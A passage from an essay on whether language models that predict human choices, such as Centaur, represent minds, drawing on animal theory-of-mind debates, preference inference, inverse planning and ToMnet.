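| Trained models that beat the best untrained one | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Model size made almost no difference when predicting new people in familiar experiments. A 0.6-billion-parameter model with wider adapters than Centaur's matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter original. More participants would not have helped much either, since each doubling of the data brought a smaller improvement than the one before. Kolluri and colleagues saw a similar plateau when predicting new participants in survey experiments.

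Larger models did much better on new experiments, however, and the improvement showed no sign of leveling off. Binz and colleagues had noticed the same thing on a smaller scale when they trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, which predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but transferred less reliably to others.

A plausible explanation is that the two tests depend on different knowledge. The usual patterns of response predict new people in a familiar experiment fairly well, and a small model can learn those patterns. In a new experiment, the model has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text before its training on psychology data, and larger models learn more from text. If so, part of Centaur's success on new experiments comes from Llama's original training on text.

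### Psych-201 and the effect of making assistants

Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people and covers a wider range of experiments and nationalities than Psych-101. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to compare language models at two stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows requests or reasons through problems.

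Base models predicted participants better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, but the differences were small. Binz and colleagues express them as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, and researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. The gap has grown in newer models. For the instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

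One possible reason is that developers reward assistants for correct answers, while people make mistakes. A system that solves a logic puzzle perfectly will poorly predict the answers of people who get it wrong. Binz and colleagues found the largest gaps in reasoning tasks and in experiments about language. They also checked whether assistants had become too certain of their answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the assistants were also less accurate at picking people's most likely response.

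This means that the base models underlying assistants such as GPT-4.1 might have done better in earlier studies where the assistants stood in for people. It also shows that general ability is a bad guide to how well a system predicts people.

Adding personal details such as age, education and questionnaire results to the prompt hardly changed the predictions for individuals, with d between −0.02 and 0.02. Demographic facts also did little to improve the simulations by Park and colleagues, though interviews improved them a good deal. In Psych-201, the transcript already shows how the participant has behaved, which may leave little for personal details to add.

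Centaur is an exception among models trained further after the base stage. On Psych-201 tasks it had not trained on, it predicted people better than before that training, with an average d of 0.28. Training on human choices can therefore improve predictions in new experiments. Oh and Gobet found that only three of their 14 models beat the best untrained one, but this doesn't contradict that, because many of the 14 were much smaller than the untrained model.

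### A predictor without a theory

Oh and Gobet defend these models against the charge that they ignore the task, but they do not regard them as theories of cognition. A theory would propose a mechanism, such as a memory store of a certain size, and explain how it produces a choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more strongly, describing Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. It adds that such a system could model data that did not come from humans. The 35% result does not refute this claim, because training on the artificial agent's choices would probably have taught Centaur to predict the agent.

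Binz and colleagues looked for signs of human-like processing inside the network. Centaur's internal states predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did. But the predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts which key people press.

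Oh and Gobet propose a more modest role, which is to find gaps in theories. If a general model predicts some choices that a theory gets wrong, those choices are predictable in principle and the theory is missing something. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people choose between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

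Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of ratings and the experts' reliability. The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and anyone can see how it works. Centaur helped the researchers find this explanation, although nobody could read one from the model itself. The example also shows that a very simple formula may be enough to match Centaur on a particular task.

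### Which shortcut claims survive

The claim that Centaur can do without instructions on many tasks has held up well, but it is a weak criticism because the transcripts repeat most of what the instructions contain. The claim that earlier choices account for much of Centaur's lead over cognitive models also holds for some experiments, including the two that Binz and colleagues checked themselves. But it looks wrong as a general account of how such models work, because Oh and Gobet's models needed the content of what people saw.

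However, a system can use content and still take a shortcut. A response table, for example, could have a cell for each pair of lotteries in Psych-101, recording how often people chose each lottery. Replacing the amounts with "some points" would leave no cell to look up, so the table's retention would be close to zero, much like that of the models Oh and Gobet tested. Ablation can show which information a system depends on, but not whether it has learned anything more general than how people responded to that information before.

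Only new experiments can rule out such a table, so they are better evidence than new participants. How much better depends on how different the new experiment is. Swapping spaceships for magic carpets is a much easier test than the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and Centaur passed the first but did badly on the second. A convincing test would hold out whole experiments, compare the system with its own base model and with a rule that repeats the last choice, and then have the system generate complete sessions itself.

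By these standards, Centaur is a human model in the broad sense, though it generalizes unevenly. We can't tell from its scores whether any of its internal variables play the role of a belief or a desire, because a very different mechanism could produce the same predictions.

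## When a hidden variable counts as a mental state

Animal psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone trained Centaur. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and researchers still disagree. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) gives the philosopher Robert Lurz's definitions of the two main positions. In the first, chimpanzees are mindreaders, which predict other chimpanzees by applying concepts such as seeing and believing to them. In the second, they are behavior-readers, which lack such concepts and rely on the links they know between behavior and its surroundings. A behavior-reader would still model other chimpanzees in the broad sense, but only a mindreader would model their minds.

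Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, starts from the fact that anyone who works out another's state of mind has to do it from behavior and its surroundings, since nothing else is visible. Mindreading must therefore be a special kind of behavior-reading, and Whiten tries to say what distinguishes it from other kinds.

### Nine links or six

Whiten's answer was the intervening variable, a single internal quantity that many situations affect and that in turn affects many reactions. Psychologists had long used such variables to explain animal behavior, and Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, illustrates them with thirst. An animal that has gone hours without water, eaten dry food or been injected with salt water presses a lever for water more often, drinks more, and tolerates more bitter quinine in the water.

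A psychologist could record a link between each of three causes and each of three effects, which takes nine links. Or the psychologist could suppose that all three causes raise one hidden quantity, thirst, which produces the effects. That takes only six links, three into thirst and three out of it. In general, *n* causes and *m* effects need *n* × *m* direct links, but only *n* + *m* through a hidden variable.

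| Causes | Effects | Direct links | Links through one hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

The hidden variable also allows predictions that separate links do not. Suppose each unit of thirst makes an animal press the lever 10 more times an hour and drink 5 more milliliters. The animal then spends its first afternoon in a hot room and presses 30 more times an hour. A psychologist who uses thirst to explain this infers three extra units and expects the animal to drink 15 more milliliters, while one who has only a list of separate links must offer it water and measure how much it drinks.

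The prediction could be wrong, because heat might make the animal restless instead of thirsty. A single hidden variable needs fewer links, but it works only if the effects rise and fall together.

Whiten suggests that a mindreading animal treats other animals much as the psychologist treats the thirsty animal. In a diagram that Heyes reproduces, animal A might see B hide food at a certain spot, see B watch while C hides food there, or see B watch C glance at the spot. A encodes all three as "B knows food is there". If B is a dominant rival, A then doesn't bother to reach for the food first, and doesn't act as if the spot were empty while B is there. If B is a partner, A doesn't signal that there is food. Knowledge links these three causes to three effects, as thirst did in the earlier example.

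The clinic's system could, in the same way, use a variable for whether a patient remembers the appointment. A recent booking, a text and a call from a relative would all raise its value. The variable would affect whether the patient comes, whether he cancels in time and whether he brings the right papers.

However, plenty of intervening variables have nothing to do with minds. The charge in a phone's battery depends on the temperature, the age of the battery and the hours since the phone was plugged in, and it affects the brightness of the screen, the speed of the processor and when the phone shuts down. To get from an intervening variable to mindreading, we need an argument with three premises:

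1. The observer treats situations alike even though they have no surface feature in common.
2. The most economical explanation is that the observer represents one hidden variable behind them.
3. A variable with the causes and effects of seeing or believing represents seeing or believing.

Critics have attacked all three.

### Situations with nothing in common

Heyes doubts that researchers can easily find situations with nothing in common. She imagines a chimpanzee called Arthur, who has learned to hold back from food if a dominant rival hid it or watched someone else hide it. Arthur now sees the rival watch a third animal glance repeatedly at the food's location. He holds back, even though he has never tried and failed to get food after seeing this. On Whiten's account, this would be evidence that Arthur thinks the rival knows where the food is.

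Heyes gives two other explanations. Glancing at a spot may look like hiding something there. Or Arthur may have learned to associate glancing with hiding, because animals that hide food usually glance at the place before and afterwards. Seeing the glance would then remind him of the hiding, along with whatever he had learned about it. Experiments show that rats form such indirect associations.

The situations must therefore look different and also be unconnected in the observer's experience. This is hard to satisfy with a language model, because its training text contains many sentences in which people glance, hide things and know where those things are. A clinic system that has learned only from attendance records would be easier to test.

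Animals can also learn the answer during the test. Heyes describes an experiment from 1990 in which two trainers each pointed at a cup and a chimpanzee chose which cup to search for food. One trainer had watched the food go into a cup, and the other had been out of the room. Two chimpanzees learned to trust the trainer who had been present. The researchers then kept both trainers in the room and put a bag over one's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees more often chose the cup indicated by the trainer without the bag, but in the first five trials they did no better than chance. They had probably just learned a new cue, rather than understood that the bag kept the trainer from seeing.

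Heyes uses "submentalising" for general processes of attention, learning and memory that can look like mindreading. In one experiment she describes, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room more slowly when a human figure in the room was facing only some of them. An arrow in place of the figure slowed people just as much, presumably because both directed attention to one side of the room. The slowdown therefore does not by itself show that people automatically take in what the figure sees.

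In *Apes Submentalise*, Heyes made a similar objection to the best-known evidence that apes understand false beliefs. That evidence comes from *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016), which tracked apes' eyes as they watched films. In one film, a man in a green shirt watched someone in a King Kong suit hide a brick in one of two boxes. While the man was out of the room, King Kong moved the brick to the other box and then took it away. When the man returned, the apes tended to look at the box where he had last seen the brick. Heyes suggested that the green shirt might have reminded them where the brick was when they last saw that color. If so, a film with colored shapes instead of actors should produce the same eye movements.

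Kano, Krupenye and colleagues made such a film and report in *Submentalizing Cannot Explain Belief-Based Action Anticipation in Apes* that the apes showed no significant preference for the correct box. This counts against the green shirt as the explanation. But the shapes also drew much less anticipatory looking overall, which made a preference harder to detect.

Kano and colleagues also object that Heyes has to propose a different mechanism for each experiment, whereas an understanding of others could explain success in all of them. This argument appeals to parsimony, which is just as controversial.

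### What parsimony favors

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form concepts about regularities in behavior. But they argue that adding a mental variable, in this case a theory of mind, neither explains more nor makes the explanation simpler.

Borg (2018) lays out the argument in steps in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*. An animal's only evidence about another's mind is the other's behavior and surroundings, so its success can always be explained in terms of those alone. We should prefer this lower-level explanation and therefore treat the animal as a behavior-reader.

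Andrews (2016) recounts in *Snipping or Editing?* that Povinelli and Vonk give the behavior-reader a database of specific behaviors and of patterns across them, a network of statistical relationships between these, and the ability to calculate what others will probably do next. A mindreader needs all of this too, since it can't infer that a rival has seen the food without noticing where the rival's head is pointing. If the observed behavior already predicts what the rival will do next, a belief about the rival's mind is an extra step.

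Borg notes that the same reasoning could apply to infants, and even to adults when they predict someone's behavior without explaining how. Povinelli does not go that far. Adults plainly have concepts of belief and desire, and it would be odd to conclude that they stop using them whenever they give no explanation. The argument shows that behavior-reading is possible in each case, but not that it actually happens.

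Povinelli and Vonk count the steps between what a chimpanzee sees and what it does, and mindreading adds one. Whiten, who defends mindreading as the more economical explanation, instead counts the links the chimpanzee needs to cover many situations, and a hidden variable removes some. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, observes that some behaviorist explanation could replace the mental one in every example in the chapter. The behaviorist explanation is also more economical in simple cases, but Whiten argues that the mental one becomes more economical as the network of causes and effects grows.

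Statisticians have a way to make such comparisons exact. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, recommends the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which he writes as

score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, and a higher score is better. If each link in the thirst example counts as one quantity, *k* is 9 for the model with direct links and 6 for the model with a hidden variable. The model with direct links scores higher only if its logarithm is higher by more than 3, which means it must make the data about 20 times as probable. It won't do so if the three effects move together.

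AIC estimates how accurately a model will predict new data from the same source. Sober points out that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. A good score for a model with a hidden variable is therefore a reason to use the model for prediction, but it doesn't prove that anything in the animal's head corresponds to that variable.

Sober later proposed an experiment to find out. Andrews describes two existing tasks in which chimpanzees could steal food from a person. In one they overwhelmingly chose an opaque tunnel over a clear one, and in the other a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. Sober suggested giving the same animals both tasks in quick succession. If a single thought such as "the person will notice me" drives both choices, a chimpanzee that chooses the opaque tunnel should be more likely than others to choose the quiet trapdoor. If each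 choice comes from its own rule, success at one task should not predict success at the other.

Andrews replies that a behavior-reader could also connect the two tasks, using the concept of detection. Detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee might notice that it got the food in the past when nobody detected it, either because it stayed behind a rock or because it kept quiet. It would then choose both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor, with no concept of seeing or hearing. A correlation could also arise because some chimpanzees may just be more alert than others on the day.

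In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck argues that Sober's approach does not defeat Povinelli and Vonk's objection, but that model selection can help if we apply it to the chimpanzee's own model of other chimpanzees. A chimpanzee has to predict its rivals from limited experience, just as a scientist has to predict new data from a limited sample. A model with fewer adjustable quantities is less likely to fit chance patterns, so mindreading could give an animal an advantage even if behavior-reading is possible.

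This fits the news-recommendation experiment by Li and colleagues, where shared weights helped most when data were scarce. A hidden variable should likewise be most useful to an observer with little experience of each situation. This advantage is a reason to expect that evolution or training might produce such a variable, but it doesn't show that a particular chimpanzee or network has one. The main candidates for mindreading are large-brained animals, which suggests that a hidden variable may take few resources to use but be hard to acquire.

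### The goggles test

An experiment could separate the two positions if it gave an animal no behavior to read. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed one that researchers now call the goggles test. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for color, and finds that it can see through the red pair but not the blue. Without ever having watched anyone else use the goggles, it then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. If it expects a person wearing the red pair to see and a person wearing the blue pair not to, it seems to be applying its own experience of seeing to someone else.

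Researchers have since adapted the test for several species, using blindfolds, masks or screens:

| Participants | Task | Did their own experience make the expected difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Infants of 18 months | Following a blindfolded adult's gaze | Yes |
| Chimpanzees | Following the gaze of a person in a mask | No |
| Chimpanzees | Stealing food from a person | Yes |
| Ravens | Protecting hidden food from rivals | Yes |
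| Great apes | Watching a film of a person who goes behind a screen | Yes for looking time, no for first looks |
| Dogs | Following a person's gaze, and stealing food | No |

For the film experiment in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a white cloth screen. The cloth was see-through from close up for about half of the apes and opaque for the others, but the two screens looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man sees an object go into one of two boxes and then hides behind the screen. While he is there, someone moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

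A man behind an opaque screen would still expect the object to be in the first box, while a man behind a see-through one would know it was gone. Apes that had experienced the screen as opaque looked longer at the first box than at the other, while apes that had experienced it as see-through showed no significant preference. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033). But the direction of the apes' first look did not differ between the groups. The main result also rests on only 30 of the 47 apes, because the other 17 never looked at either box during the six seconds.

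This experiment improves on earlier ones. Both groups saw the same film, so the man's behavior can't explain the difference between them. A rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" isn't enough either, because the ape must first work out what the man saw.

Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through <seeing through>*, reply that the apes still didn't need a concept of seeing. They reconstruct the reasoning of an ape in the see-through group and delete every step that mentions seeing. The remaining steps are roughly that this cloth doesn't block the line between things on either side of it, that the man is now behind the cloth, and that therefore nothing blocks the line between him and the object. They say these steps, together with what the ape knows about how people act, are enough to predict what the man will do.

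They support this with an example in which an ape watches objects pass behind an empty frame and remain in view. Someone then turns the frame edge-on, so the ape can no longer see the opening. A man stands on one side of the frame, and a banana is on the other. The ape could know that nothing blocks the line between the man and the banana without having any idea what the man experiences.

The empty frame is only partly comparable to the cloth screens, because it lets hands and bananas through as well as light. An ape could therefore understand the opening in purely physical terms. Both cloth screens would stop a hand, and they differ mainly in what someone behind them can see. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* that a barrier is opaque or transparent only in relation to a visual system that perceives it from a certain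 position. The apes must at least have learned something about how the cloth affects looking and applied it to someone else.

Andrews has a different objection. An ape that wears opaque goggles may learn that it can't *do* things in them, such as find food or avoid walls. It could then steal from a person wearing those goggles because it expects that person to be unable to do things, without thinking about what the person sees.

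Heyes answers objections of this kind by asking for independent evidence. Critics can always invent another concept that an animal might have used, but no experiment in any science rules out every imaginable rival explanation. She thinks we should take a proposed concept seriously once other experiments suggest that animals have it. This seems right as a rule for research, although it means that no single goggles test can settle the dispute.

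The dogs, by contrast, had learned about the barriers. Lonardo and colleagues put a transparent screen in one tunnel and an opaque one in another. When the dogs wanted to watch a hidden experimenter, 23 of the 32 in the first experiment went straight to the tunnel they could see through. Yet they followed the experimenter's gaze just as often when an opaque screen blocked her view, and in a second experiment they didn't prefer to steal the treat she couldn't see. Lonardo and colleagues caution that the task may not have motivated the dogs enough. Still, the results show that a system can know a fact from its own point of view and fail to use it when predicting someone else.

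### When a variable is about seeing

By this stage, the critics accept that the ape has a variable that goes down when an opaque screen is in the way, when a rival's back is turned and when the ape could not see through the same cloth. They also accept that this variable affects where the ape expects a person to search and which food it tries to steal. They call the variable "line of gaze" or "detection", while the defenders call it "seeing".

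Andrews doubts that the choice of word matters much. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between causes and effects, would find it hard to deny that a creature that tracks this role is tracking a mental state. Povinelli came close to agreeing in a 2007 article that Andrews quotes, where he and Derek Penn accepted that grouping very different behaviors by their common mental cause would count as using a variable for a mental state. Andrews concludes that a mindreader need not have an extra step that a behavior-reader lacks, and that in some cases knowing the regularities in behavior is the same as knowing about the mental state.

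She adds that language would not settle the matter, because a system could learn to talk about minds from other speakers without having mental concepts. She was writing about animals, but her point applies directly to language models. A chatbot that explains a missed appointment by saying the patient forgot may have a variable for forgetting, or it may only have learned when people give that explanation.

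On the functional view, a variable may play only part of a mental state's role. Heyes favors an intermediate account called minimal theory of mind, by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, in which an animal may represent that another has "registered" an object at the place where the other animal last encountered it. Like a belief, a registration guides action and can be out of date, but it can't represent a mistake about what an object is. If a man sees the red side of a toy and later its blue side, he may believe there are two toys, and an observer who tracks only registrations could not predict what he does as a result. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that their film tested only beliefs about location, so registering could explain their results.

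Mazzone (2014), in *Mental states as generalizations from experience*, argues that behavior-reading and early mindreading are both generalization from perceptual experience, which makes the opposition between them less sharp. The same associative mechanism could produce Whiten's intervening variables, and projecting one's own inner experience onto others would require no major computational advance beyond it.

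This fits what we know about neural networks, where one training procedure can produce both narrow rules and very general variables. If Mazzone is right, there may be no sharp point at which a predictor of behavior becomes a model of minds. There is little reason to say that a variable represents seeing if it responds only to open eyes. There is much more reason if it also responds correctly to darkness, mirrors, screens and borrowed goggles, and affects many kinds of predicted behavior. Transfer to new situations matters more than transfer to new people because it is evidence of this breadth.

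Researchers can also look for such a variable inside a network, which they can't easily do with a chimpanzee. But they would have to show that it affects the predictions. The construct scores in Chiron did not. They would also need to check more than one variable, since a person's behavior usually depends on several mental states together.

### The same behavior with different goals

A system that has variables for mental states may still attribute behavior to the wrong ones. A patient who misses an appointment may not have wanted to go, or may have wanted to go and made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone can never settle which explanation is right.

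They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation. The reward function, *R*, gives a score to each action in each situation according to the person's goals. The planner, *p*, is the person's decision procedure, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair of planner and reward function fits the person if

*p*(*R*) = π

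An observer sees only π and wants to know *p* and *R*. This resembles being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Fully rational: always picks the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Fully anti-rational: always picks the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
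| Indifferent: follows a fixed list of actions and ignores the scores | 0 for everything |

Suppose a patient keeps his appointments on dry days and misses them on wet ones. On the rational account, he gets exactly what he wants by staying home in the rain. On the anti-rational account, he wants to come on wet days and stay away on dry ones, but always does the opposite. On the indifferent account, he wants nothing. Most people would guess that he wants the treatment but finds the journey unpleasant, or forgets when his routine changes.

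All of these accounts can predict the same attendance in any weather. Neither more data nor a held-out test will distinguish them, because their predictions match for untried situations as well as recorded ones. This limit is stricter than the one in Block's argument, because the degenerate accounts, unlike a complete lookup table, need not be impossibly large.

Simplicity doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any program for a pair that fits can also generate the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The degenerate pairs need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. The sensible pair is probably more complex, because it must also specify which parts of the behavior are wishes and which are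 mistakes.

Anyone who wants to help the patient needs to know which explanation is right, but a clinic that only wants to predict how many patients will come does not. If he prefers to stay at home in the rain, the clinic should offer him another day. If he forgets, it should send a reminder. Under the anti-rational account, the clinic would treat each of his choices as the opposite of what he wants.

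To choose between the accounts, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. We might assume that people mostly get what they want in simple and familiar situations, that forgetting is an error and not a preference, or that what people say about their wishes is usually true. People routinely apply such assumptions to one another and largely agree on them, which is why the degenerate accounts seem silly.

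Knowledge of how the brain produces behavior could rule out some planners, but we would still need an assumption of this kind to call one part of that process a goal and another part an error. A language model's training text at least contains such assumptions, since people often write sentences like "I meant to go, but I forgot," while the clinic's attendance records contain nothing similar. But writing that sentence is also behavior, and it helps a system tell wishes from mistakes only if the system assumes that people usually mean what they say.

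## Combining beliefs, aims and circumstances

A patient may miss his Tuesday appointment because he thinks it is on Thursday, because he is afraid of the results or because the buses are on strike. To predict his behavior well, a system has to work out how such beliefs, aims and obstacles act together, which takes more than one intervening variable.

Suppose the clinic sorts its patients by the belief, the aim and the obstacle that matter most on the day:

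| Kind | Parts |
|---|---|
| Belief about the appointment | It is on Tuesday (true); it is on Thursday; the clinic has canceled it; it is only a routine check; it will hurt; the clinic drops patients who miss one |
| Aim | Get treated; avoid bad news; keep a day's pay; please a relative; leave this clinic |
| Obstacle | Bus strike; sick child; night shift; heavy snow |

These parts combine into 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 situations. A response table needs separate data for each one, so the clinic would need 12,000 patients to put 100 in every cell. With 1,200 patients spread evenly, each cell gets 10. But 200 of those patients share each belief, 240 share each aim and 300 face each obstacle. A model with compositional structure can therefore learn about its 15 parts from far fewer records, provided it also has a rule for combining them.

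Adding effects together, as the clinic's regression did for deadlines and doctors' names, works poorly for beliefs and aims. Suppose 70% of patients who want treatment come to their appointments, and 85% of those who also believe that the clinic drops people who miss one. Among patients who want to leave the clinic, 40% come. For patients who want to leave and hold this belief, addition predicts 40 + 15 = 55%. But these patients think they can get what they want by staying at home, so their attendance is probably below 40%. Adding on the log-odds scale doesn't help, because the belief would still raise predicted attendance. A better rule is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, as far as obstacles allow.

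### Withholding combinations

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used "systematicity" to describe how people who have one ability also have certain related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because each entry can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difference to the two thoughts having the same parts, with each part meaning roughly the same in both. They concluded that the neural networks of their day, which they thought lacked such parts, could explain systematic thought only by implementing a system of symbols.

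The clinic's table is limited in the same way as the phrase book. It may have an accurate rate for patients who want treatment and think the appointment is on Thursday, but no rate for patients who think the same and want to avoid bad news.

To test a predictor for systematicity, the clinic can withhold some combinations while keeping every belief, aim and obstacle in the training data. It might train the system on 90 of the 120 situations and test it on the other 30. If the clinic withholds a belief and an aim only when it snows, the system can copy the rate for the same belief and aim during a bus strike. The test is harder if the clinic withholds the pair under all four obstacles. The most informative pairs to withhold are those for which adding the separate effects of belief and aim gives the wrong answer, as it does for patients who want the clinic to drop them.

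Fodor and Pylyshyn add in a footnote that a thought can have complex content even if its representation has no matching parts. A clinic table with all 120 cells filled in advance would therefore pass the test without any such parts, like Block's machine.

### From an action back to a belief and a desire

Inverse planning has a built-in rule for combining beliefs and desires. It takes a model of how people choose actions and runs it backward to infer from an action what the person probably wanted. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used it to infer an agent's goal and then predict what the agent would do in a new situation or under new constraints. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand one another.

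A later version, from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, also infers beliefs. For a single action, the formula is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the person's desires, S the situation and P what the person perceives. B₀ is the person's belief before looking, B₁ the belief afterwards, and B stands for both. From right to left, the four factors are the observer's starting assumptions, what the person would see in that situation, how seeing it would change the belief, and how likely the resulting belief and desires are to produce the action. The sign ∝ means the observer then scales the results to add up to 1.

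In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He sees a Korean food truck but walks past it and around a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this inferred that he liked Mexican food best, even though there was no Mexican truck in the scene, and that he had wrongly expected to find one around the corner.

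A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the inference works. The student believes either that the far truck is Mexican or that it is Lebanese. His favorite food is either Mexican or Korean. The favorite is worth 4 points, the other is worth 2, and Lebanese food is worth 0. Walking to the far truck takes away 1 point. The four combinations of belief and favorite are equally likely at first, and he chooses by the same logit formula that McFadden used for commuters. If he likes Mexican food best and expects it around the corner, walking on scores 4 − 1 = 3 and stopping for Korean food scores 2. His chance of walking on is then e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%.

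| He thinks the far truck is | His favorite is | Chance that he walks on | Probability once he has walked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 73.1% | 87.8% |
| Mexican | Korean | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Lebanese | Korean | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Each figure in the last column is the chance to its left divided by the sum of all four chances. The student's action made one belief and one desire likely together, but the model can still revise one without the other. Suppose the next day he can see from his office that the far truck is Lebanese. The model keeps its estimate of his tastes, replaces the belief, and gives a 96% probability that he will stop at the Korean truck, whereas a system that expected him to repeat himself would predict that he will walk around the corner again.

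Baker and colleagues compared their full model with simpler ones. One assumed that the student always knew where every truck was, so it could not represent a false belief. Another left out beliefs and desires and linked the student's movements directly to people's ratings. The full model matched the ratings well, and the comparisons showed that each of its components contributed. But the ratings were people's opinions about an animated triangle, so the match is evidence about how people explain behavior, and only indirect evidence about how well the method would predict a real student.

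The model represents minds because its designers built it to do so. They also assumed that the student is approximately rational, the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid. This doesn't show whether a system would find the same structure by learning from behavior.

### A network with separate parts for character and mental state

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried this with ToMnet, a neural network trained to predict what artificial agents would do next as they moved around a small grid. A character net condensed an agent's earlier episodes into a list of numbers. A mental state net combined that list with the agent's moves so far in the current episode to produce a second list. A prediction net used both lists and the current state of the grid. The researchers did not specify what any of the numbers should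 stand for.

"Machine Theory of Mind" tested ToMnet on a version of the Sally-Anne test. In this classic children's test, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the grid version, an agent saw its favorite object but had to visit another square before going back for it. The objects sometimes swapped places in the meantime. The agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it, while ToMnet could see the whole grid.

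When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would still head for the old location. In a broader test, its predictions were about as sensitive to what agents could see when its training included no swaps as when it did. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to the agents' vision and overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

The researchers named the two nets according to the data each receives, so the names are not evidence that one represents character and the other a state of mind. Better evidence comes from a version that had to compress its description of each agent. Some numbers in that description varied with the kind of agent and others with the agent's favorite object, so the network had learned to separate two of the factors.

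But Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test whether ToMnet could recombine them. They trained it on 120 agents (three kinds, four favorite objects and ten copies of each pairing) and tested it on 120 new ones with the same pairings, which is equivalent to testing new-person transfer. To test for systematicity, they could have withheld from training every agent of one kind that preferred the blue object. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributes the performance of ToMnet-N, a later network of this type, mainly to pattern recognition.

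### Changing the aim or changing the world

A system can separate one factor from the rest and still confuse the others. Psychologists check for this using devaluation, in which they make a reward less attractive and see whether an animal or person stops working for it without relearning the task.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an extended version. Participants learn two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with the two rewards swapped for some participants and the two final images swapped for others. Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they have not seen since the change. In both cases, the starting image that used to lead to the worse reward now leads to the better one.

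Some learners can handle one change and not the other. The successor representation stores, for each starting point, which states usually follow and how often, and keeps the rewards separately. The value of a starting point *x* is then

V(*x*) = Σ M(*x*, *y*) × *r*(*y*)

Here M(*x*, *y*) is the time the learner expects to spend in state *y* after *x*, with later visits counting for less, and *r*(*y*) is the reward in *y*. As *Reward Bases* points out, a learner that has stored M can recompute every value as soon as a reward changes.

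Suppose start A leads to a state worth 10 points and start B to one worth 1 point, and ignore the discount for later visits:

| What changes | Value the learner gives A | Correct value of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| The rewards trade places | 1 | 1 |
| The paths trade places | 10 | 1 |

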